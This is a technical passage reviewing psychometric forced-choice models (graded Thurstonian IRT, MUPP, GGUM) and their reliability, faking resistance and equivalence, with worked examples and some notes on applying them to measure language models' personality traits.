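On the seven-point scale that Okada and colleagues use, higher answers favour the right-hand statement. In their model, the predicted utility of a statement is μ = aθ, where θ is the respondent's level on the trait that the statement measures and a is its discrimination. (In the binary model, μ was a statement's average utility over all respondents. Here it is the part that depends on the respondent's trait.) The scaled difference between the right-hand and left-hand utilities is

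η = (μR − μL)/√2,

and the probability of an answer of k or higher is

P(Y ≥ k) = logistic(η − κₖ₋₁), for k = 2, …, 7.

This is the graded response model with the difference between two utilities in place of a single inclination. Each pair has its own six thresholds, κ₁ < … < κ₆, which also account for any difference in the statements' average appeal. If most respondents find the right-hand statement more accurate, that pair's thresholds are all lower, so a 7 is weaker evidence about any one respondent's traits.

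Suppose the thresholds are −2, −1, −0.3, 0.3, 1 and 2, and the respondent's utilities are 1 for the right-hand statement and 0 for the left-hand one. Then η = 1/√2 = 0.71, and the chance of answering 5 or higher is logistic(0.71 − 0.3) = 0.60. The last column of the table shows a respondent whose two utilities are equal.

| Answer k | P(Y ≥ k), utilities 1 and 0 | P(Y = k), utilities 1 and 0 | P(Y = k), equal utilities |
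|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Utilities of 3 and 2, or of −2 and −3, give the same probabilities as utilities of 1 and 0, so even a graded answer does not show how well either statement fits.

With only two categories, one threshold remains and the model becomes

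P(right over left) = logistic(η − κ),

which is the binary Thurstonian model with a logistic curve in place of the normal one. Merging categories has the same effect. If a researcher records only whether each answer was 5 or higher, the binary model holds with κ = 0.3 and the same η. The choice of curve mainly changes the size of the parameters. With κ = 0, the example gives logistic(0.71) = 0.67 but Φ(0.71) = 0.76, because logistic noise is more spread out. Discriminations from a logistic model therefore come out about 1.7 times as large as those from a normal one.

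The √2 comes from the version with normal noise. In *Ordinal Factor Analysis of Graded-Preference Questionnaire Data*, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2018) developed that version from their binary model. They divide the utility difference and the thresholds by √(ψᵢ² + ψₖ²), the standard deviation of the two statements' combined errors. For separate pairs they set both variances to 1, so the divisor is √2. In their 2011 paper they set both to 0.5, so the divisor is 1, and loadings from the two papers differ by a factor of √2 even when the models agree. In the logistic version the √2 only affects the units of a, since multiplying every a by √2 would cancel it.

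### How much information grading adds

Bürkner (2022), in *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments*, works out how much of the information in the underlying utility difference survives when the respondent reports only a category. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and let sₖ be threshold k minus the respondent's expected utility difference. The surviving share is

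Σ (φ(sₖ) − φ(sₖ₋₁))² / (Φ(sₖ) − Φ(sₖ₋₁)),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The sum runs over all the categories, and the outermost thresholds are at minus and plus infinity. With more and more categories the share approaches 1, as if the respondent had reported the utility difference itself.

The next table applies this formula to a two-way choice with a threshold at 0 and to a five-point answer with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

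| Respondent's expected utility difference | Share kept by two categories | Share kept by five categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 91% |
| 1 | 44% | 86% |
| 2 | 13% | 64% |
| 3 | 1% | 27% |

A two-way choice provides almost no information when it is predictable, but a graded answer can still distinguish a clear preference from an overwhelming one.

Bürkner finds that, on average, two categories keep about 13 percent of the information, five keep 65 percent and ten keep 85 percent. Ranking three statements yields 39 percent, three times as much as one two-way choice. By these figures, a five-point answer gives as much information as five two-way choices. However, Bürkner drew the thresholds at random with a standard deviation of 3, so the single threshold in a two-way choice is typically about two units from the centre, where the choice gives little information. If the threshold splits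 respondents evenly, five categories keep only about 1.4 times as much information as two.

Social desirability can also move the thresholds off centre. If one statement sounds much better than the other and respondents react to that, almost everyone leans the same way, which puts most respondents in the lower rows of the table. Grading limits the loss but does not remove it. Bürkner suggests that graded pairs may tolerate slightly worse matching on desirability than two-way pairs, but still considers matching mandatory.

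Nor can grading replace mixed keying. Bürkner gives formulas for the information that a pair would provide if respondents could report the utility difference exactly. With loadings λ₁ and λ₂, standardized so that each utility has a variance of 1, the information is

(λ₁ − λ₂)² / (2 − λ₁² − λ₂²) about the average of the two traits, and

(λ₁ + λ₂)² / (4(2 − λ₁² − λ₂²)) about the difference between them.

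For loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, these are 0.04 and 0.49. If the second statement is negatively keyed, they become 1.96 and 0.01. One mixed pair therefore provides as much information about the average as 49 positively keyed pairs, however finely respondents grade their answers.

Bürkner proves that, in a balanced questionnaire, the scores are most accurate when half the pairs are mixed. In an example with five traits and 20 pairs, the standard error of a trait score is 0.37 for the best mixed design and 0.73 for the best positively keyed one. Positively keyed pairs can still give a reliability above 0.8, but the conditions are demanding. One combination that works is 90 pairs with five response categories, ten traits of which some correlate negatively, loadings averaging 0.8, and a difference of 0.2 between the loadings in each pair.

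Most of these results assume that the respondent reports the difference exactly and that the researcher already knows the item parameters. *Measuring Personality When Stakes Are High*, by Lingel, Bürkner and colleagues, tested graded pairs more directly in 960 simulated conditions. More response categories generally raised reliability. Scores were reliable and nearly free of ipsativity when half of the pairs were mixed, or when an algorithm used the loadings of positively keyed statements to choose which ones to pair. Reliability was lower and some ipsativity remained when only 20 percent of the pairs were mixed, or when positively keyed statements were paired without the algorithm.

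### Graded answers from people

The main empirical example in Brown and Maydeu-Olivares compares graded preferences with ratings of the same statements. In it, 595 psychology students at the University of Barcelona answered a Spanish version of the Big Five questionnaire from the 2011 paper. Grading a whole block at once is awkward (*Multidimensional Generalized Partial Preference Model for Forced-Choice Items* describes the graded format as practical only for pairs), so Brown and Maydeu-Olivares split each of the 20 blocks of three into its three pairs and showed the 60 pairs in random order. For each pair, the students chose one of five answers, from "much more" for one statement through "equal" to "much more" for the other. They then rated the 60 statements on a five-point scale.

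Because statements recur across separate pairs, the model needs the extra error term for inconsistent choices. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares assumed that this term has the same variance for all 60 pairs. A questionnaire that uses each statement only once, like the one Okada and colleagues gave to language models, does not need the term.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares did not collect binary choices, so they simulated them by merging the five categories into two, with "equal" grouped with one side, and estimated reliability again.

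| Trait | Two categories (merged) | Five-category preferences | Five-point ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Extraversion | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Openness | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Agreeableness | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The Spearman–Brown formula, which relates a test's reliability to its length, implies that a questionnaire with two-way choices would have to be about 1.6 to 1.8 times as long to match the graded one. This gain is useful but well short of the factor of five that Bürkner's averages imply. The graded questionnaire would have to be 1.8 to 1.9 times as long to match the ratings, even though both had 60 questions. Grading closes slightly more than half of the average reliability gap between the merged two-way choices and the ratings. Real two-way choices might do somewhat better than the merged ones, because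 students who felt neutral would not all have chosen the same side.

Scores from the graded preferences and the ratings had correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. After correction for unreliability, the correlations were 0.94 for agreeableness and at least 0.98 for the other four traits, so the two formats seem to measure nearly the same traits. The model for graded preferences fitted better, with a root mean square error of approximation of 0.047, compared with 0.059 for the ratings. With neuroticism reversed, the average correlation between traits was 0.14 for the graded preferences and 0.20 for the ratings. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares attribute the higher correlation in the ratings to socially desirable responding. They think the effect was small because the students had been promised personal feedback and had little reason to distort their answers.

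Zhang, Luo and Li (2024), in *Moving beyond Likert and Traditional Forced-Choice Scales*, ran a larger comparison that included real two-way choices. They tested forced-choice questionnaires with two, four and five response options against rating scales with the same numbers of options. They used two samples with more than 4,000 respondents, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *New paper points to better way to assess noncognitive abilities*. Ratings were more reliable than choices with two options, but the two formats were similarly reliable with four or five, a better result for graded preferences than the one from Barcelona. The forced-choice answers also fitted the expected trait structure better than the ratings did. Respondents found forced choice more demanding than rating but harder to fake, and graded choices easier than two-way ones.

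Respondents' impressions are weak evidence of how hard a format is to fake. Schulte, Kaup and colleagues (2024) tested faking directly in *The Fakeability of Personality Measurement with Graded Paired Comparisons*. Their 573 participants completed a personality questionnaire with either ratings or graded pairs, first honestly and then as if applying for a job. Participants raised their scores in both formats, but less with graded pairs. However, honest scores predicted applicant scores no better with graded pairs than with ratings, and under some conditions the association was negative. The smaller inflation therefore would not have helped an employer rank applicants by their true traits. The amount of faking on a pair correlated almost perfectly with the difference in desirability between its two statements, which supports Bürkner's insistence on matching.

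### The return of response styles

Some people favour the ends of a scale and others favour the middle, whatever the question is about. Either habit can affect answers on a graded scale, but not a two-way choice. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares note that in graded preferences such a habit affects the judged difference between two statements, not the utility of each statement.

Suppose the respondent in the earlier example is quick to use extreme answers, so their thresholds are half as far from zero: −1, −0.5, −0.15, 0.15, 0.5 and 1. With utilities of 1 and 0, the probability of answering 7 rises from 0.22 to 0.43. A researcher who assumes the original thresholds for everyone would need a utility difference of 2.4, instead of 1, to explain that probability. Over a whole questionnaire, this habit would push the respondent's scores further from the average in whichever direction they lean, while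 a habit of choosing middle answers would pull the scores towards the average. In both cases, the respondent still tends to prefer the same statements.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Schulte and colleagues call the effects negligible, but they rely on a market-research experiment in which 122 students compared brands or products (De Beuckelaer, Toonen and Davidov, 2013, *On the optimal number of scale points in graded paired comparisons*). Zhang and colleagues have more evidence, and it comes from questionnaires about people. They found that response styles still affected graded choices, but less than they affected ratings. Respondents showed a moderate tendency towards extreme answers in the four-option format, which has no middle option, and weak tendencies towards both the extremes and the middle in the five-option format. Zhang and colleagues recommend the five-option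 format where extreme responding is a concern.

For people, then, a five-point graded scale seems worth using, since it can replace a substantial number of extra questions and response styles affect it only weakly. It could be less worthwhile for a language model that favours a few numbers on the scale. A researcher can check by merging the graded answers into two categories, fitting the binary model and comparing the two sets of scores. If respondents who often gave extreme answers move towards the average by more than the loss of reliability would explain, their original scores partly reflected how they used the scale. The check needs no new data, but the researcher must decide how to treat neutral answers, for example by assigning them to each side in turn and seeing whether the result changes.

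## The multi-unidimensional pairwise preference model

Thurstonian IRT treats a choice as a direct comparison of two utilities. In the multi-unidimensional pairwise preference model (MUPP), the respondent instead judges separately whether each statement describes them, and the choice follows from those two judgements. The model is called multi-unidimensional because a questionnaire can measure many traits, but each statement measures only one.

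Stark (2002) developed the first version of the model in *A New IRT Approach to Test Construction and Scoring*, a doctoral dissertation on personality tests that are hard to fake. Stark paired statements that measure different traits but sound about equally good, and derived a way to score the choices. Other researchers had tried to correct for faking afterwards by adjusting scores with a measure of social desirability, with little success. Stark, Chernyshenko and Drasgow (2005), in *An IRT Approach to Constructing and Scoring Pairwise Preference Items*, gave the model its present name and set out a procedure for building tests with it.

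### Two judgements and one choice

Suppose a respondent would endorse statement s with probability A and statement t with probability B. Asked to pick one, the respondent first judges each statement separately. If they endorse only one, they pick it. If they endorse both or neither, they judge both again until they endorse only one. With A = 0.8 and B = 0.6, a round of judging can end in four ways.

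| Judgements | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses s, rejects t | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | picks s |
| Rejects s, endorses t | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | picks t |
| Endorses both | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | judges again |
| Rejects both | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | judges again |

More than half of the rounds produce no choice. Each new round has the same probabilities as the last, so the undecided rounds favour neither statement, and only the first two rows matter:

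P(s over t) = A(1 − B) / [A(1 − B) + (1 − A)B].

In the example this is 0.32/0.44, or 0.73.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of picking s over t equal the odds of endorsing s divided by the odds of endorsing t, or 4/1.5 = 2.67 here. The ratio is the same for a respondent who would endorse s with probability 0.4 and t with probability 0.2, so that respondent also picks s 73 percent of the time. As in Thurstonian IRT, we cannot tell from a single choice whether the respondent likes both statements or neither.

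Drasgow, Chernyshenko and colleagues (2023) explicitly state the model's central assumption in *Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS) Pre-Implementation Documentation*, which is that the respondent judges the two statements independently. A statement must therefore be equally easy to endorse whichever statement it is paired with. The contrast effect that Thurstone described would violate this assumption.

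### The curve behind each judgement

The probabilities A and B can come from any model of a single trait. MUPP normally uses the generalized graded unfolding model (GGUM), an ideal-point model that Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin introduced in 2000. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* explains that the GGUM separates disagreement "from below" and "from above", which look identical in the data. A respondent who never defers would reject "I sometimes defer to a manager" from below, and one who always defers would reject it from above.

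If respondents can only agree or disagree, there are four hidden responses. The model gives each a weight that depends on θ − δ, the distance between the respondent's trait θ and the statement's position δ.

| Hidden response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Disagree from below | 1 |
| Agree from below | exp(α[(θ − δ) − τ]) |
| Agree from above | exp(α[2(θ − δ) − τ]) |
| Disagree from above | exp(3α(θ − δ)) |

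The probability of endorsing the statement is the sum of the two "agree" weights divided by the sum of all four. If α = 1, δ = 0 and τ = −1, the four weights for a respondent at θ = 2 are 1, 20.1, 148.4 and 403.4, so the probability is 168.5/572.9 = 0.29. The probability is also 0.29 at θ = −2, but most of the weight there is on disagreeing from below. At θ = 0 the weights are 1, 2.72, 2.72 and 1, and the probability reaches its maximum of 0.73.

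The discrimination α controls how sharply endorsement falls with distance. Raising it to 2 in this example lifts the peak to 0.88 and lowers the probability at θ = ±2 to 0.12. The threshold τ controls how readily respondents endorse the statement overall. The peak probability is logistic(−ατ), so a more negative τ makes the curve higher and wider. With τ = −2 and α = 1, the probabilities become 0.88 at the peak and 0.53 at θ = ±2. (The documentation of the mupp package, a piece of software for fitting these models, describes a larger τ as making a statement more attractive, but the formula it gives implies the opposite.)

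Real statements often lie towards one end of their trait. Drasgow and colleagues give α = 0.87, δ = 1.39 and τ = −3.23 for the tolerance statement "My close friends come from a diverse range of backgrounds". The probability of endorsing it rises from 0.27 at θ = −3 to 0.86 at θ = 0 and peaks at 0.94, then falls only to 0.83 at θ = 3. Over the range of θ that includes most people, this curve looks much like one from a dominance model.

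The GGUM is also limited by its symmetric curve, which makes someone two units above a statement's position as likely to endorse it as someone two units below. Another limit is that the model assumes respondents far from the statement in either direction will disagree with it. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* gives a counterexample from a survey on immigration. People at both extremes may strongly agree that undocumented immigration is an important issue that must be addressed, while people in the middle care less. Reversing the answer codes before fitting the model solves the problem, but only if the researcher knows in advance which statements need it.

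### Calibrating statements before pairing them

Stark and colleagues use two steps. First, people respond to single statements, and the researcher uses their answers to estimate each statement's α, δ and τ. Then the researcher pairs statements, gives the pairs to new respondents, and scores their choices with the statement parameters held fixed.

Under the independence assumption, a statement's partner doesn't affect how a respondent judges it, so the researcher can calibrate each statement once and then pair it with any other. This saves a lot of work in TAPAS, a test that Drasgow and colleagues document and that the US military has given to more than two million applicants for enlistment. A version that the Army introduced in 2019 measures 17 traits with 40 to 50 statements each. Even at 40 per trait, the 680 statements can form more than 230,000 pairs, too many to calibrate one by one.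 In the usual Thurstonian approach, by contrast, every pair has its own threshold, which the researcher estimates from answers to that pair.

The military's test developers also ask a pretest group to answer in a way that makes a good impression. They use these answers to estimate each statement's desirability, then pair statements of similar desirability. They estimate α, δ and τ from the responses of people told to answer honestly.

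A researcher can also skip the first step and estimate the statement parameters directly from choices between pairs. *Comparison of Parameter Estimation Approaches for Multi-Unidimensional Pairwise Preference Tests* (Tu, 2021) compared the two approaches on simulated data, varying the test length, the number of traits, the sample size and the correlations between traits. Both scored respondents about equally accurately, but the two-step approach recovered the statement parameters better. This makes sense because each choice depends on the parameters of two statements, while an answer to a single statement depends only on that statement's parameters. However, simulated respondents follow rules set by the researcher, so the result cannot show that people judge a statement the same way alone and in a pair.

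### Why some pairs measure a single trait

Designers of Thurstonian questionnaires avoid pairing two statements about the same trait because such pairs usually provide little information. But Stark and colleagues include a few of these pairs to fix each respondent's position on the scale.

Suppose every statement has α = 1 and τ = −1. Respondent X has θ = 1 on trait a and θ = 0 on trait b, while respondent Y is one unit lower on both. The table shows how often each respondent would pick the first statement in three kinds of pair.

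| Pair | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Position 2 on trait a, against position 2 on trait b | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Position 2 on trait a, against position −2 on trait b | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Position 1 on trait a, against position −1 on trait a | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The first pair hardly separates X from Y, much like a pair of positively keyed statements in Thurstonian IRT. The second pair separates them well. It is the ideal-point counterpart of mixed keying, pairing a statement from the high end of one trait with one from the low end of another. The third pair also separates them, because only trait a affects the choice and the respondent tends to pick the statement closer to their own position.

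The second and third pairs share a weakness because statements from opposite ends of a trait usually differ in how good they sound. Drasgow and colleagues describe a trade-off in which statements further apart on a trait give more information but are harder to match on desirability. The military test therefore requires the two statements in a single-trait pair to be between 1 and 3.5 units apart. If the two had the same position and the same α, a respondent's trait level would not affect the probability of choosing either one.

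A test designer worried about faking will want as few single-trait pairs as possible. Stark and colleagues simulated one-trait and two-trait tests to find out whether a few were enough. The scores were accurate even when only about 15 percent of the pairs measured a single trait.

This result holds for at most two traits and for respondents who behave exactly as the model describes. The military test measures many more traits with a similar share of single-trait pairs, 32 out of 170 (19 percent). Its designers have not always treated these pairs as essential for every trait, since two earlier versions had none for traits such as achievement and self-control.

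### Scoring respondents

Stark and colleagues score respondents by Bayes modal estimation, which is another name for the MAP method used in Thurstonian IRT. Drasgow and colleagues assume that each trait has a standard normal distribution and that the traits are uncorrelated, whereas the Thurstonian scoring formula includes the correlations between traits.

Early simulations showed that the usual formula overstated the uncertainty in these scores, so the military test now estimates each person's uncertainty by simulation. After the last question, the program uses the person's estimated traits to generate 50 new sets of answers to the same pairs, then scores each set. The standard deviation of the 50 scores on a trait is used as the standard error for that trait. The spread of estimates depends on things like the length of the test, so scores from different versions cannot be compared directly.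 The developers therefore convert scores to percentiles among applicants who took the same version.

*Comparing Approaches to Estimating Person Parameters for the MUPP Model* (LaHuis, Blackmore and Ammons, 2025) tested several ways of computing the scores. With few traits, the two best methods were averaging over a full grid of possible trait values and drawing samples from their probability distribution. With more traits, sampling was the most accurate. The number of pairs per trait mattered most, consistent with Drasgow and colleagues' advice to use at least ten.

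### Choosing pairs during the test

An adaptive test uses a respondent's earlier answers to choose the next question. MUPP suits this well because a program can form a new pair from any two calibrated statements and immediately calculate how informative it would be.

The military test starts from a list of trait combinations, such as achievement with team orientation, in random order. For each combination, the program forms all the pairs that meet its rules on desirability, position and reuse. No statement may appear more than twice, and 75 other pairs must come between its two appearances. The program then calculates how much information each pair would give about a respondent with the current estimated traits. It picks at random from the pairs that give at least 70 percent of the maximum, because always choosing the best pair would show many applicants the same questions. After each answer,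 it updates the trait estimates and moves to the next combination.

In *Adaptive Testing with Multidimensional Pairwise Preference Items*, Stark, Chernyshenko and colleagues (2012) ran four simulations of pairwise preference tests with up to 25 traits. Adaptive item selection improved accuracy about as much as it does in ordinary one-trait tests. According to Drasgow and colleagues, an adaptive test can match the precision of a test with twice as many randomly chosen pairs. Stark and colleagues also gave a 15-trait adaptive test to real respondents, and the correlations between scores followed the expected pattern.

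One question from the military test pairs a statement about achievement (α = 1.92, δ = 2.88, τ = −3.99) with one about team orientation (α = 2.31, δ = 4.39, τ = −5.49). Under the model, an applicant who is average on both traits would endorse the first with probability 0.89 and the second with probability 0.93, and so would pick the first 40 percent of the time. For an applicant one unit higher on achievement, this rises to 82 percent. Both statements are so far above the average that almost every applicant lies below them, where the probability of endorsement still rises with the trait.

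If people chose the way the model describes, an average applicant in this example would endorse both statements in most rounds and need about six rounds to decide. The applicant whose answer Drasgow and colleagues reproduce took only 4.25 seconds, including reading time. People probably don't literally go through these judgements, so the formula is best treated as a description of how choices depend on traits. Drasgow and colleagues, who include the model's three original developers, report that it describes applicants' answers fairly well but not excellently.

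### Rankings, dominance statements and background information

The original model covers only pairs. *Comparing Traditional and IRT Scoring of Forced-Choice Tests* (Hontangas, de la Torre and colleagues, 2015) extended it to larger blocks in which respondents pick the best statement, pick the best and the worst, or rank all the statements. The ranking version with GGUM curves, known as GGUM-RANK, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the respondent picks the best statement in the block, then the best of those that remain, and so on.

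Suppose that a respondent would endorse three statements with probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The respondent picks the first statement when they endorse it and reject the other two, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16. The same calculation gives 0.06 for the second statement and 0.04 for the third. These three probabilities sum to 0.26, so the first statement is ranked first with probability 0.16/0.26 = 0.62. The second then beats the third with probability 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, so the full ranking has a probability of 0.37. A block of four statements has 24 possible rankings, and according to the mupp package's documentation, the derivatives needed for scoring quickly become unwieldy.

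MUPP-2PL replaces the ideal-point curve with a dominance curve, the two-parameter logistic model, in which A = logistic(a₁θ₁ + d₁) and B = logistic(a₂θ₂ + d₂). Here a is a statement's discrimination and d is its overall appeal. Dividing the odds of endorsing s by the odds of endorsing t gives

P(s over t) = logistic(a₁θ₁ − a₂θ₂ + c), with c = d₁ − d₂,

which has the same form as the binary Thurstonian model with a logistic curve. *A 2PLM-RANK Multidimensional Forced-Choice Model* extends this version to rankings.

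In *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales*, Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues (2019) applied MUPP-2PL to a Big Five questionnaire. Psychology students in Madrid rated 60 statements and also chose between them in 30 pairs, and 558 gave complete and attentive answers. The two statements in each pair measured different Big Five traits, and a third of the pairs combined a positively keyed statement with a negatively keyed one. Kreitchmann and colleagues dropped the ten pairs whose statements matched their intended traits least well before fitting the final models to data from half of the students.

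The forced-choice scores were considerably less reliable than the ratings, and Kreitchmann and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire would need more pairs. Among the forced-choice scores, conscientiousness correlated most strongly with university entrance grades, in line with earlier meta-analyses. But openness ratings corrected for response biases predicted grades much better than forced-choice openness scores did. Only 85 students reported their grades, so both findings are tentative.

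The latest variant, in *Improving Latent Trait Estimation in Multidimensional Forced Choice Measures* (published online in Applied Psychological Measurement, January 2026), adds latent regression. In a latent regression, a respondent's expected trait level depends on other facts about them, such as age or occupation, instead of being the same for everyone. This can make scores more accurate when a questionnaire is short. It also pulls each score towards the average for similar respondents. If a researcher scored language models this way with the developer as a predictor, two models from the same developer would get more similar scores than they would from their answers alone.

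### Language models

No published study appears to have fitted MUPP to language models' answers. In the closest example, Okada and colleagues use pairs of statements but score the answers with a Thurstonian model. Bosnjakovic also compares language models on traits without correct answers, but uses rank-based statistics such as the Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether several groups' answers tend to differ in rank.

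To fit MUPP, a researcher would first need statement parameters. Taking them from human data would mean assuming that each statement has the same position and appeal for language models as for people. Estimating new ones would require many language models or personas with a wide spread of trait levels.

Researchers can test MUPP's central assumption on language models in a way that is hard with people, who remember their earlier answers. A researcher can present each statement alone in hundreds of separate conversations, estimate A and B from how often the language model agrees with each, and then present the two statements as a pair. If the language model endorses s in 80 percent of conversations and t in 60 percent, MUPP predicts that it will pick s in 73 percent of the paired conversations. If it picked s in 95 percent, parameters calibrated on single statements would not carry over to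 that pair.

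## Where the two models agree and where they differ

Thurstonian IRT and MUPP use different rules of choice, but for pairs this difference matters much less than the shape of the curve that links each statement to its trait. Brown's framework helps explain why. It describes any forced-choice model by its answer format, the link between statement and trait, and the rule of choice.

The table compares three models on these features and some practical ones. The third is MUPP-2PL, the dominance version of MUPP, which Morillo, Leenen and colleagues (2016) proposed in *A Dominance Variant Under the Multi-Unidimensional Pairwise-Preference Framework*.

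| | Thurstonian IRT | Original MUPP | MUPP-2PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | pick, rank or grade | pick | pick |
| Block size | two or more | two (later versions allow more) | two (later versions allow more) |
| Link between statement and trait | dominance | ideal point | dominance |
| Rule of choice | the larger utility wins | endorse one statement and reject the other | endorse one statement and reject the other |
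| Usual order of calibration | directly from choices | single statements first, then pairs | directly from choices |
| How the scale is fixed | standardized traits and loadings that vary | calibration of single statements, plus a few same-trait pairs | standardized traits and loadings that vary |
| Graded answers | yes, with extra thresholds | no | only by adding thresholds, as in Thurstonian IRT |

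When Brown classified the existing models by link and rule, no model combined a dominance link with MUPP's rule, and no model for several traits combined an ideal-point link with Thurstone's rule. MUPP-2PL provides the first combination. The generalized Thurstonian unfolding model, by Zhang, Tu and colleagues, provides the second and also accepts graded answers. A researcher can therefore choose the link and the rule separately.

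The order of calibration is also partly a matter of habit. *Study Protocol on Intentional Distortion in Personality Assessment* chooses Thurstonian IRT partly because, unlike MUPP, it doesn't require statements to be calibrated individually first. In 2016 Brown found no multi-trait ideal-point model with statement parameters estimated from real forced choices, but researchers have since developed methods for estimating them that way. Conversely, a researcher can calibrate a dominance model on ratings first. Morillo, Abad and colleagues (2019) found that MUPP-2PL parameters for a Big Five questionnaire carried over reasonably well from ratings to choices, especially the discriminations.

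Brown disagrees with Stark and colleagues about whether a questionnaire needs same-trait pairs to fix the scale. Suppose two pairs both compare trait a with trait b, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 in the first pair and 0.5 and 0.9 in the second. After removing the thresholds, a respondent's expected utility differences are 0.8θa − 0.6θb and 0.5θa − 0.9θb. Neither expression is a multiple of the other, so the two differences determine both traits without a same-trait pair. If the second pair had loadings of 0.4 and 0.3, its difference would always be half the first, and the trait values (θa, θb) = (1, 1) and (−0.5, −1) would fit equally well.

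The corresponding condition for ideal-point models is that statements about a trait must have different positions in different pairs. However, Brown knew of no general identification conditions for ideal-point models with several traits and statements of unequal discrimination, so including same-trait pairs is a reasonable precaution in the original MUPP. Even when a model is identified, its estimates can be inaccurate, as the poor results for positively keyed questionnaires show.

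### From two judgements to one difference

MUPP's rule of choice comes from Andrich, who proposed it in 1989. Under this rule, the odds of picking statement s over t are the odds of endorsing s divided by the odds of endorsing t. If A and B are the two probabilities of endorsement, taking logarithms turns that ratio into a difference:

log-odds of picking s = logit(A) − logit(B),

where logit(A) = ln(A/(1 − A)). In effect, logit(A) is the utility of s and logit(B) is the utility of t. This holds whatever curve produces A and B, so the original MUPP also compares two utilities.

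In MUPP-2PL the endorsement curves are logistic, so the log-odds of choosing the first statement are the difference between two linear functions of the traits, a₁θ₁ + d₁ and a₂θ₂ + d₂. Thurstonian IRT uses the same kind of difference, and the models differ only in the curve that converts it to a probability, which is the normal curve Φ in Thurstonian IRT and the logistic curve in MUPP-2PL. Rescaling the parameters by about 1.7 keeps the two probabilities within 0.01 of each other. For the earlier pair with an intercept of 0.1 and slopes of 0.8 and 0.6, a respondent at θa = 0 and θb = 0.5 picks the first statement with probability 0.421 under the normal curve and 0.416 under the logistic one.

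A researcher therefore can't realistically tell from choices between pairs alone whether respondents compare two utilities or judge each statement separately. To find out, the researcher would also need respondents' answers to the single statements.

Brown points out that this equivalence depends on logistic endorsement curves. With normal curves, Andrich's rule, which MUPP uses, depends on the utilities themselves and not only on the difference between them. For example, if two statements have utilities of 1 and 0, a respondent endorses them with probabilities Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(0) = 0.50. The probability of picking the first is then 0.84 under Andrich's rule and Φ(1/√2) = 0.76 under Thurstone's law. If the utilities are 3 and 2, Thurstone's law still gives 0.76, but Andrich's rule gives 0.95.

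The results for pairs are consistent with the algebra. Morillo and colleagues compared MUPP-2PL with Thurstonian IRT and concluded that the two models are theoretically very similar. On real data, their Bayesian method and the usual Thurstonian method gave similar results. The Bayesian method had some advantages in estimating trait correlations and measurement error, but these could come from the estimation method rather than the model.

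Abad, Kreitchmann and colleagues (2025), in *Pruebas de Elección Forzosa*, calibrated the same pairs under both models. The models' parameters have different units, but we can compare the level of extraversion at which a respondent who is average on the other trait is equally likely to pick either statement. For "I avoid crowds" (extraversion, negatively keyed) against "I pressure people" (agreeableness, negatively keyed), that level is 0.31 under both models. For "I stay calm" (emotional stability) against "I make friends easily" (extraversion), it is −1.75 under Thurstonian IRT and −1.91 under MUPP-2PL.

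The agreement is weaker for small loadings. In the first pair, the loading on agreeableness is 11 percent of the loading on extraversion in the Thurstonian calibration but 40 percent in the other calibration. The models can therefore give similar predictions for most respondents but different estimates of how well a particular statement measures its trait.

### Blocks of three or more

Qiu (2023), in *A dual process item response theory*, divides forced-choice models into dominance and ideal-point models. Furr and Fu (2025), in *Multidimensional Generalized Partial Preference Model for Forced-Choice Items*, divide them by how they model the choice. MUPP and its extensions use sequential selection, which treats a ranking as a series of separate picks, while Thurstonian IRT uses pairwise comparison, which derives a ranking from differences between utilities. With two statements, there is only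 one pick and one difference, so the two approaches coincide if they use equivalent utilities, but they can disagree with three.

Sequential selection assumes that the choice between the second and third statements does not depend on the one already picked. Thurstonian IRT relaxes this by letting the unique errors have different variances, which adds two parameters to each block of three. Suppose three statements have the same expected utility, but the error has a standard deviation of 2 for statement A and 1 for the other two. Under Thurstonian IRT, A comes first 40 percent of the time, last 40 percent of the time and in the middle 20 percent of the time. Under sequential selection, A would take each place a third of the time. A statement that some language models strongly favour and others strongly reject, for reasons unrelated to the trait, might show the Thurstonian pattern of coming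 first or last more often than in the middle.

*Bayesian Thurstonian IRT Modeling* (Heister, Doebler and Frick, 2025) notes that with larger blocks, the original implementation of Thurstonian IRT gives some probability to impossible answers, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. This happens because each pair has a separate threshold.

Furr and Fu tested how much such differences affect scores. They developed a third model, which assigns a utility to each complete ranking instead of to each statement, and used it to simulate 1,000 respondents answering 20 blocks of three statements about five traits. They then fitted this model, a sequential dominance model and Thurstonian IRT to the simulated answers. Thurstonian IRT failed the test of fit in every condition, but its scores, like those from the sequential model, correlated on average at 0.98 or higher with scores from the model that had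 generated the data.

The three models also gave similar scores for 538 people who answered 60 blocks of three items measuring 14 traits. Scores from Furr and Fu's model had an average correlation of 0.99 with the sequential scores and 0.98 with the Thurstonian ones. The estimated reliabilities differed more, averaging 0.74 for Thurstonian IRT and 0.68 for the other two. Furr and Fu think the Thurstonian figure was probably too high, because its scoring method treats the three comparisons in a block as independent.

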